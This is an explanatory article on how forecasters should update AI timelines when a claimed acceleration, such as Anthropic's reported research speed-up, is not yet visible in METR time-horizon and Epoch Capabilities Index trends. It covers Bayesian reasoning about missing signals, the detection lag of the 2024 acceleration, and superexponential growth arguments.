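# Updating AI timelines when a claimed capability does not yet show in benchmark trends

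## What trend data measure and how a missing signal should count

An artificial intelligence (AI) timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing a software engineer's job or running AI research without people. Forecasters usually express it as a probability distribution over dates, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. Much of their evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. They plot the scores of successive leading models against the models' release dates and fit a line or curve, called a benchmark trend, which they extend to get a first forecast. Forecasting becomes harder when someone has a reason to expect faster progress but the trend does not yet show it.

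In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a doubling (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Public charts showed little sign of this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was sceptical of the view that nothing had changed, but granted that it was a valid claim for anyone looking only at released models, which showed one upward step at Claude Mythos and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. In November the evaluation group METR published an estimate that included internal models, which Anthropic uses itself and has not released. METR estimated that the pace since October 2025 was about 1.9 times the earlier one. It tentatively attributes about 80% of that acceleration to AI itself, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams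 Building AI*.

Hardly anyone outside the company had those extra data points in August. A forecaster then had to decide how to weigh the claim against the flat chart. To decide well, they needed to know what the chart measures and how likely it was to show a change if Anthropic was right.

### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit, produces a widely shared chart of AI progress. The chart plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure because models master most benchmarks so quickly that no single benchmark can track progress for long.

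METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a trading tool by writing custom code for graphics chips takes about eight hours. To get these times, METR collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, from professionals with an average of about five years' experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, though the researchers had to estimate it for 21 tasks.

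In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, David Rein of METR explains why METR averages completion times with a geometric mean. The times spread out roughly on a logarithmic scale, and a geometric mean keeps a few very slow people from dominating. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a good objection to counting only successes. For people who know how to do each task, solving a certain kind of differential equation may take no longer than multiplying two-digit numbers by hand, yet the equation is harder in some obvious sense. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise. He said it is trying to measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, although he called this speculative.

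Next, Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task, marked every run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve for each model:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and h and β come from the fit. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fall is gradual, since horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than those at 50%.

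On a logarithmic scale, the horizon h rose nearly linearly with release date, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The doubling time for the best models' horizon was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single point, since a batch of unusually easy tasks would raise every model's horizon together without much changing the slope.

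METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts its results, corrects many common misreadings of the time horizon. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works unattended for two hours. It also does not mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times used for comparison are also those of people new to the project. On METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers.

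Two technical issues could affect whether a change of pace is visible. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time people take. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps, and a real speed-up that began as models left the flat stretch would look smaller on the chart than it was. The measurements of human time are also noisy. METR wrote in a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions that correcting for this noise might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

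*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated METR's measurements of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, used the trend in horizons to forecast the longest horizon in December 2026. In January the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. At that pace, the best model would reach somewhat under 20 hours by December. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes raising that figure to a median of 24 hours because the recent pace might have been faster than the long-run one.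 Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. This forecast gives probabilities for how capable models will be by a set date. A forecaster can also use the trend to build a timeline, which gives probabilities for when models will reach a particular ability.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI builds a long-running scale by combining existing benchmarks rather than timing people. According to Epoch AI's overview, its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks, so that a reader can compare two models even if nobody ran them on the same tests.

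Overlaps make this possible. If several models have scores on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, the pattern of scores reveals how far apart the two benchmarks lie. Epoch AI's description of the method gives the formula:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Epoch AI represents benchmark scores in terms of each model's capability (C) and each benchmark's difficulty (D) and slope (α). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates these values for all models and benchmarks at once, using only benchmark scores, then sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

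A benchmark's slope can greatly affect how much a given improvement in capability raises scores. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, the steeper of the two, and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the research behind the index, found that the capability of the leading models had risen roughly linearly over time, and that a model's capability score tracks the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). A straight line on the ECI therefore corresponds to a steady doubling time on METR's chart, and a bend in either line means the pace has changed.

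The authors say that no single number can capture what a model can do. For example, Claude models did better than the fit implied on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues that the modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps, as with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain as going from 85 to 100. If that is right, "twice as fast" on the ECI means only twice as many index points a year. The figure of 1.9 for Anthropic is this kind of comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that it comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes the company's internal test results.

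### What silence is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a belief in the light of an observation, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The rule is then a multiplication:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises confidence in the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. Trend data produce ratios at or near 1 more often than one might expect. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post, fits four growth curves to METR's results about equally well, although the curves diverge sharply in the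 years ahead. The results so far therefore give hardly any reason to prefer one curve to another.

The same rule covers missing evidence, a signal that a hypothesis might have produced by now and that nobody has seen. Suppose that a true hypothesis would have produced a visible signal by now with probability q. A false one might produce the same signal anyway, by noise or for some unrelated reason, with probability f. The chance of seeing nothing is then 1 − q if the hypothesis is true and 1 − f if it is false, so silence multiplies the odds by

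(1 − q) / (1 − f)

A forecaster might give a 30% chance to the claim that AI has sharply accelerated a company's research, and a 5% chance to a false alarm. If q is 20%, the missing signal multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, so the odds fall from 0.43 to 0.36 and the probability falls from 30% to about 27%. If q is 90%, the multiplier is 0.10/0.95, or 0.11, and the probability falls to about 4%.

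| q: chance of a visible signal by now if the claim is true | Multiplier for silence | Belief after silence | Belief if the signal appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 27% | 63% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 18% | 81% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 4% | 89% |

Two people can therefore start at 30%, look at the same flat chart, and end at 27% and 4% without either making an arithmetic mistake, because they disagree about q. Much of the disagreement between forecasters who wait for the trend and those who don't is also about q, though they rarely put a number on it.

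The false-alarm rate, f, also matters, because some signals would appear whether or not the claim is true. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* plots the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share of the total rises, even if each company's growth rate stays constant. The rising growth rate therefore has a high f and is weak evidence that AI progress itself has sped up.

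An expected signal can fail to appear several times in a row. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example from outside AI, in which new weapons deliveries to Ukraine might provoke a Russian nuclear strike. On one theory each delivery carries a 2% chance of a strike, and on the other it carries none. Someone who starts with even odds should still give the dangerous theory 48.5% after three deliveries without a strike. Confidence falls faster when a signal is more likely under the claim. If each quarter had an independent 20% chance of a signal under the claim and 5% otherwise, a forecaster who started at 30% would be just under 10% after two years without one.

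If the signal is missing because the test cannot register the change at all, repeating the test adds little fresh evidence, so eight quarterly readings are worth little more than one.

### Why a signal may be missing

A flat chart may mean that the capability is absent. It may also mean that the change is real but too recent to appear in the data, that the test cannot measure it, or that nobody has run the test on the model in question. Only the absence of the capability counts against the claim. A true claim could go unseen for any of the other three reasons, and a forecaster estimates q by asking how likely they are.

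The claimed capability may be absent even when the people claiming it are sincere. Companies have relied on surveys of their own staff, and in May 2026 METR criticised Anthropic's use of one in a risk report from that February. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. In another METR study, which came up in Rein's interview, open-source developers were bad at estimating how much AI had helped them. When a company's announcement rests on employees' impressions, its likelihood ratio may be close to 1.

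A recent speedup can be hard to detect because its effect is still small relative to measurement error. If the doubling time halved from seven months to three and a half, the best time horizon after three months would be only about 35% above the old trend. By Cotra's account, the 95% interval for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Short records cause the same difficulty. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a break in several measures and found none in WeirdML, but it notes that the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The test therefore had limited power to detect a change.

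Some tests cannot show a change in ability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard responds to changes in ability near that level and hardly at all elsewhere. For the same reason, a suite that runs out of hard tasks stops registering improvement. Subject matter also limits what a test can show. The measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer, and progress on work that is harder to check may have a different pace.

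Sometimes no measurement is available. METR's results page covers only public models, so an internal model would not appear there. Public models can be missing too, because each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and METR skips some releases. In spring 2026, the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that enough time has passed for a real change to stand out from the noise. If it has, there is a 60% chance that the test covers the skill that improved, and if both are true, a 60% chance that someone has run the test on the right model and published the result. Although each condition is more likely than not, multiplying the three probabilities gives only about a 22% chance that all of them hold, which is q.

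A low q was defensible for Anthropic's August 2026 claim, given what outsiders could know then. The claim concerned research inside the company, and the charts left out internal models, as METR noted on its page. Someone who expected Anthropic to release its improvements within a few months had reason to set q higher, because some of the gain should then have reached the public charts. At a q of 50%, that person would have lowered their credence in the claim substantially, from 30% to 18%, without dismissing it.

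### Moving before the data arrive

Some forecasters accept all this and still prefer to hold their estimate where it is until the trend settles the matter. Whether they can do so consistently depends on what they expect the trend to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on reasoning and AI risk, set out the relevant rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Before an observation, the average of the beliefs one might hold after it, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the belief one holds now. For a hypothesis H and a possible signal E:

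P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | no E) × P(no E)

The forecaster with a q of 20% can check this. There is a 9.5% chance of a signal, which would raise the belief to 63%, and a 90.5% chance of no signal, which would lower it to 26.5%. The weighted average is 30%, the same as the starting belief. The most likely outcome is a small decrease, which the rare large increase offsets.

Suppose someone gives a sharp acceleration a 10% chance, but also sees a 60% chance that next year's charts will raise their estimate to 50%. These numbers are inconsistent. A 60% chance of holding 50% contributes 30 points to the average of their possible future estimates, so today's estimate should be at least 30%. It should still be below 50%, because the convincing charts may never come. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith states the general limit in a 2023 essay on predictable updating about AI risk: nobody should think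 it more than 50% likely that their credence in something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold.

Waiting is consistent with the rule if a forecaster has already given the acceleration a fair probability and expects, on balance, to be neither more nor less convinced next year. Carlsmith adds that people should generally expect evidence to move them towards the truth, so those who think a danger unlikely should expect to become less worried, and that repeatedly becoming more worried is a warning sign. Shortening a timeline at every new release is the same kind of warning sign.

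Many of the reasons for expecting a change before the charts show it are mechanism arguments, which rest on how AI systems or AI research work rather than on a fitted trend. One such argument is that AI now writes much of the code for experiments and better experiments produce better AI, so progress should lead to more progress. A plausible mechanism raises a forecaster's prior, the probability they give the hypothesis before looking at the scores, but it adds no data to the chart. Although an ideal reasoner would already have considered the mechanism, real forecasters often have not, and they can properly revise their priors when they hear of it.

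The argument also affects q, because the mechanism it proposes has implications for when and where effects should appear. If AI speeds up research only once it can take over most of the steps, charts from before that point should look flat whether or not the argument is sound, so their flatness should count as almost no evidence against it. If a modest amount of help should already shorten the time between models, q is higher and a flat chart counts against the argument.

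Lowering q also makes the signal weaker evidence if it does appear, as the last column of the table shows. With q at 90%, seeing the signal would raise the belief to 89%, but with q at 20%, it would raise it only to 63%. Yudkowsky takes his example of someone refusing to accept this trade-off from Friedrich Spee, a priest who in 1631 described witch trials in which a wicked life proved guilt and so did a virtuous one, since witches supposedly pretend to be good. A forecaster who treats a rising chart as proof of acceleration and a flat one as proof that companies are hiding their best models is reasoning in the same way. So is a sceptic who calls a flat chart decisive but blames the choice of tasks once it bends upward. Both can guard against this by writing down q and f before the next result comes out.

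## The 2024 acceleration and how long it took to confirm

During 2024, the leading AI models began to improve about 90% faster on the ECI and about 40% faster on METR's time horizon. Hints of the change appeared in March 2025, but the analyses that tested for it directly came out between November 2025 and April 2026. The acceleration turned out to be real, so these dates give a rough idea of how long forecasters may have to wait if they rely on the trend to confirm one.

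### Locating the break

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Developers trained such models with heavy reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. Epoch AI points out that in the same few months developers also began using more computing power for each answer, so the term "reasoning model" covers several changes.

Between March 2023 and February 2024, the best ECI score rose only slightly, from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 126.6 for Claude 3 Opus. It then climbed to 142.3 with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and to 154.0 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

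In late December 2025, Epoch AI published an estimate of when the pace had changed. Its analysts used the 17 models that had set a new record, out of 149 released over four years. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, tried 5,000 possible dates for the break, and chose the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast. For METR's time horizons, Epoch AI put the break in October 2024 and the acceleration at 40%.

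Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so the analysts penalised the two-line model for its extra parameters. The data still favoured it, with a Bayes factor of 5.7. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio for two competing models, so someone who had given the acceleration a 30% chance should have moved to about 71%, which is a large update but leaves real doubt. When the analysts refitted the model to resampled data, the 90% intervals were 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

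Even the latest date in that interval is before o1-preview's release. One likely reason is that the method forces the two lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope, the fitted line would have to steepen before the jump to reach the later scores. Some of the early rise may also be real. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, scored 132.3 in May 2024, although the interval for that score ran from 125 to 134.

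### From first hints to confirmation

The first hint of an acceleration came in the March 2025 version of the paper that introduced the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues wrote that progress in 2024 and early 2025 might be faster than the long-run trend, since o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above it, but that the gap was hard to distinguish from noise. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months, instead of the long-run seven. The whole 2024–2025 period included only six models, too few for the researchers to trust an extrapolation.

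According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the results, fitting only the recent data brought forward the predicted arrival of AI that can do month-long tasks by about two and a half years. A second dataset, built from real software issues, had an even shorter doubling time, but METR suspected that the dataset underestimated how long the easy tasks take humans, which would make the trend look steeper than it was.

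Kwa and colleagues also suggested that growth may have sped up because developers had started using reinforcement learning to train models to take many steps towards a goal. They thought this was more likely to raise the growth rate than to leave it unchanged, but said it could be a one-time boost. METR kept seven months as its headline figure and reported the faster fit beside it, which was reasonable given only six data points and a plausible explanation.

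On 16 April 2025, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's o3. The model's time horizon was about an hour and a half, compared with 54 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out less than two months earlier. In the revised paper, Kwa and colleagues report that o3 lies above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006, meaning that a gap this large would be very unlikely if o3 followed that trend.

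Some people updated at once. In the LessWrong discussion *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, one commenter noted that time horizons had doubled every 3.5 months over the past year. They guessed that this pace would continue for well-defined tasks, on which companies can use reinforcement learning, while horizons for more realistic work would keep doubling every seven months. Another wrote that their belief in long timelines increasingly depended on progress failing to spread beyond formally verifiable domains. They could not tell from a single model whether progress had sped up or made a one-off jump. Their case relied on both the result and the reinforcement learning explanation for it, and later measurements confirmed the faster pace on METR's tasks.

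In July, METR looked at other fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which covers nine existing benchmarks. The median doubling time was about four months, though self-driving was improving much more slowly, at around 0.6 doublings a year. The next day, a web page titled *Jolting Hypothesis Confirmed* (2025) quoted these results. That was premature, because most of the nine results were evidence only of how fast capabilities were improving, not of whether that pace had changed. METR wrote more cautiously in its *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) that capabilities "may have recently advanced even faster than the long-term trend".

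In November 2025, Ho and colleagues tested directly for an acceleration. They found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, narrowly missing the threshold of 2 they had set for declaring an acceleration. Epoch AI's estimate followed in December.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added to the evidence with a new task suite. It gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, which excludes the long-run doubling time of 196 days. The old tasks gave 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211 days that included the long-run figure. For models released since 2024, the new tasks gave 89 days and the old ones 109. Part of the apparent acceleration therefore depended on which tasks METR used. The new suite steepened the trend by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's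 by 55%.

In her forecasts that same month, Cotra still treated the question as open. Epoch AI's more demanding test came out that April.

The table counts the months from each estimated break to each publication, taking the middle of October for METR's.

| Published | Source and result | Months after ECI break | Months after METR break |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Kwa and colleagues: trend may be faster | 11 | 5 |
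| April 2025 | METR: o3 well above the old trend | 12 | 6 |
| November 2025 | Ho and colleagues: 1.95-fold, just under their threshold | 20 | 13 |
| December 2025 | Epoch AI: break favoured by a factor of 5.7 | 21 | 14 |
| January 2026 | METR: interval excludes the long-run doubling time | 22 | 15 |
| April 2026 | Epoch AI: acceleration on three of four measures | 24 | 18 |

The detection lag, the time between a real change of pace and the date when the data can show it, was therefore about 20 to 24 months on the ECI and 13 to 18 months on METR's time horizon. The break dates are uncertain, so the lags are too. For the December 2025 ECI estimate, the lag would have been 16 months if the pace changed in August 2024 and 33 months if it changed in March 2023.

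Some of this delay occurred because the measures did not yet exist. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, after both estimated breaks. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, the ECI dates from October 2025, so nobody could have seen the index change in the spring of 2024. Now that both measures exist, a similar change could be detected sooner. How much sooner depends on how often new models are released and how much their scores vary.

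### How long a change of pace takes to show

Suppose the doubling time falls overnight from seven months to four, and one new leading model appears every two months. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each model's measured horizon typically lies half a doubling above or below the true trend, a factor of about 1.4 either way. An analyst who knows the old pace and the date of the change wants to know when the new slope will be distinguishable from the old one.

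On a scale where one unit is one doubling, the old slope is 1/7 of a doubling a month and the new one is 1/4. The difference is about 0.107. The analyst fits a line to the models released since the change. The standard error of its slope, which is the typical size of the error due to scatter, is approximately

standard error ≈ s × √(12/n) / T

where s is the scatter, n is the number of models and T is the number of months they cover. More models shrink the error, but a longer period shrinks it faster, because T divides the whole expression while n sits under a square root. Time also brings more models, so waiting helps twice.

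A common rule is to accept a difference once it is at least two standard errors. After 13 months there are about 6.5 models, and the standard error of the slope is 0.5 × √(12/6.5) / 13, or 0.052. Twice that is just under 0.107, the difference in slope between the old and new trends, so the change takes about 13 months to reach the threshold. By then the best horizon has grown about 9.5-fold, compared with 3.6-fold under the old trend.

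Even at thirteen months, the chance of detecting a real change is only about half, because the true difference then equals the threshold and scatter will push the measured difference below it about half the time. The same arithmetic gives q, the chance that a real change would have produced a visible signal, for any length of wait. The false-alarm rate, f, is about 2% at this threshold. The last column applies the rule for missing evidence to a starting probability of 30%.

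| Months since the change | Growth in horizon (old trend) | q | Belief if the test shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8-fold (1.8) | 9% | 29% |
| 9 | 4.8-fold (2.4) | 21% | 26% |
| 13 | 9.5-fold (3.6) | 50% | 18% |
| 18 | 23-fold (5.9) | 91% | 4% |

A forecaster who sees no bend in the benchmark trend after six months has learned almost nothing about whether progress accelerated. If there is still no bend after a year and a half, they should have largely given up the hypothesis that it did.

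If the scatter were a full doubling, the even-bet point would move from 13 months to about 20. If models arrived every month instead of every two, it would move to about 10. The size of the change affects the wait most. A 40% acceleration like the one Epoch AI found in METR's data would cut the doubling time from seven months to five, and would take about 19 months to reach two standard errors. In practice, analysts needed less time than that, 13 to 18 months.

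### Looking for a break without knowing its date

Unlike real analysts, the analyst in this example knew when the pace had changed. Without that date, an analyst cannot be sure which models belong on the new line. A gentle bend that began early can fit the same points about as well as a sharp one that began late, so an error in the date causes an error in the slope, and vice versa. A strong new model may be the start of a steeper trend or an isolated jump, and analysts can tell which only after the next few releases. The old slope is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* warns about the scores from before 2023, although its conclusions change little without them.

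Searching for the date also produces false alarms. A test of one date might have a 5% chance of flagging a change that never happened. If an analyst ran ten independent tests and reported the most striking result, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it stays above 5%. A stricter threshold corrects for this but delays confirmation. Requiring three standard errors instead of two moves the even-bet point in the example from 13 months to about 17.

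Ho and colleagues measured this trade-off with simulated data. They generated benchmark scores from histories in which models suddenly began to improve twice as fast, then fitted a line with one break and used the method to estimate the date of that break. When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the method detected the change within two to three months. This was far faster than in the worked example, partly because the simulations had dozens of new models a year instead of six.

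Ho and colleagues then ran the method on histories with no acceleration. It raised a false alarm in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If such a detector also catches nine in ten real accelerations, someone who gave an acceleration a 30% chance should raise that to only about 50% after an alarm, and lower it to about 6% if there is no alarm. Such a detector is therefore most informative when it finds nothing. Ho and colleagues recommend using their method alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further study.

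### Epoch AI's test of April 2026

In December, Epoch AI had compared a bent line only with a straight one, leaving smoothly accelerating curves for later. It tested those curves in April 2026. Because a flexible curve can always fit past data closely, Epoch AI now asked which curves, if fitted only to earlier scores, would have predicted the later ones.

The analysts began with four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combination of several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. They prepared each dataset in four ways, because the choice of models can create a false trend. For example, if companies release models more often, a chart with one point per release can make progress look faster. One of the four versions corrects for this by filling in the days between releases.

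Next they chose eight candidate curves:

- a single straight line, meaning a constant pace
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a straight line that may bend, if a statistical criterion favours a break
- five smooth curves that steepen over time, from a slight logarithmic bend through quadratic, power-law and exponential growth to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date

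The comparison used expanding-window cross-validation. For METR's data, the analysts first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and used it to predict the later ones. They then added one more model to the fitting data, refitted every curve and predicted again, repeating this until they reached the end of the record. Each prediction therefore used only data from before the models being predicted, as a real forecast would. The main score was the average size of the errors on models released within six months of the cutoff. The analysts chose the six-month window beforehand, as a compromise between testing forecasts over a realistic distance and working with a short record.

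Finally, the analysts checked whether the winning curve had come first by chance. They dropped one observation at a time, or a block of 10% of the days in the daily datasets, and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the result held across the four ways of preparing the data. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This split relies on hindsight, since an analyst in early 2024 would not have known to make it.

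On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, possibly because the benchmark has only a short record from before reasoning models. Epoch AI's other explanation is that recent training has not targeted WeirdML's setting, which gives models five attempts and no outside tools. A program scores WeirdML too, so if this explanation is right, easy checking was not enough to speed up progress, and developers also had to train for that kind of work. *WeirdML Time Horizons* likewise fits the benchmark well with one curve from June 2023 to February 2026, but it uses the same benchmark and has no measured human times to check against, so it adds little independent support.

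The three positive results are not fully independent either. The mathematics index uses benchmarks that Ho and colleagues had also used to build the scale behind the ECI. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* goes further, arguing that people design benchmarks in response to current models. The bends in the ECI and the time horizon could therefore both come from how people measure AI, in which case their agreement would do little to confirm the acceleration.

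Ho and colleagues found evidence against one version of this worry, that companies tune their models to the tests they advertise. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading companies report than on ones they do not, but the gap was not statistically significant. For scale, the leading models gain about 0.55 units a year. The comparison covers only benchmarks from 2024 onwards and cannot rule out subtler artefacts. An acceleration in programming and mathematics is still the simplest reading of the data, but the evidence for a general acceleration is weaker.

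Epoch AI could not determine which form the acceleration took or give a precise growth rate, because on each of the three measures several steepening curves predicted about as well as the best one. The curves' forecasts differ little over six months but enormously over several years, since a straight line at the new pace keeps the doubling time constant while a hyperbola shortens it towards zero. To choose between them in April 2026, a forecaster needed a reason from outside the scores, such as the argument that doubling times must shorten as tasks get longer.

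## The argument that task lengths must grow ever faster

In March 2025, when METR had just published its first time horizons, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that each doubling of the horizon would take about 10% less time than the one before. Forecasters call this superexponential growth. He and the forecaster Eli Lifland roughly calculated that it would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2028. Kokotajlo defines AGI as AI that does everything professionals can do, at least as well and for less money.

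### Why long tasks might stop getting harder

Kokotajlo asked readers to imagine an AI that almost never fails at tasks that take a professional ten years. If task lengths kept doubling at a steady rate, the AI would still need four more doublings, perhaps two more years of progress, before it could do tasks that take 160 years. He found this hard to believe, because an AI that can finish a ten-year project has already learned to plan and to recover from its errors, and a longer project requires much the same skills.

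He also put the argument in terms of skills. If an AI can do tasks up to a certain length but no longer, it must lack some skill that matters only for longer tasks. A worker needs many skills for a six-minute job and a good number more for an hour-long one, but few extra skills to go from a one-day job to a ten-day one. Each doubling of task length therefore requires fewer new skills than the last, so if AIs pick up skills at a constant rate, each doubling takes less time.

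Readers questioned the constant rate. Examples of year-long projects are much scarcer than examples of hour-long ones, so models may take longer to learn the skills that year-long projects require. Skills also improve gradually, and a model may need to get better at all of them to handle longer tasks.

Kokotajlo's second argument came from the definition of AGI. An AI that matches professionals on tasks of every length has an unlimited horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. When readers pressed him, he conceded that this holds only if the horizon compares AIs with people. METR counts whether an AI completes a task at all, and on that measure horizons could grow smoothly forever. One reader added an example from chess. The thinking time a grandmaster needs to beat the best program would have risen steadily until about the era of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and then become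 infinite, without any sudden jump in the programs' ability.

Another reader pointed out that the argument from definition gives no reason to expect AGI sooner. Anyone who accepts it has added a requirement that the old trend cannot meet, which if anything should lengthen their timeline. The skills argument is different, because it gives a cause for shorter doublings. One of the METR paper's authors largely agreed with Kokotajlo, but said the team had left the idea out because any such forecast depends heavily on priors. Nobody could tell from the data whether doublings would shrink by 10% or 20%.

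### What a 10% reduction implies

If the first doubling takes T months, the next takes 0.9T, the one after that 0.81T, and so on. These times form a geometric series:

time for n doublings = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero and the total approaches 10T, so even infinitely many doublings would take only ten times as long as the first. If the first doubling takes seven months, METR's long-run doubling time, the horizon becomes unbounded after 70 months. If it takes four months, which METR thought possible for 2024, the horizon becomes unbounded after 40. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the total approaches only 5T, or 20 months when the first doubling takes four.

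The table starts from a one-hour horizon and a four-month doubling time, and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Doublings | Horizon | Months if each doubling takes 10% less | Months if doublings stay at four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 hours | 7.6 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 hours | 13.8 | 16 |
| 8 | 6 working weeks | 22.8 | 32 |
| 12 | 2 working years | 28.7 | 48 |
| 16 | 33 working years | 32.6 | 64 |
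| No limit | Unbounded | 40 | Never |

After four doublings, the faster-than-exponential curve is only about two months ahead of the plain exponential. Its horizon is then about 1.5 times as long, a gap that the scatter between models can easily hide. After three years, the two forecasts differ widely.

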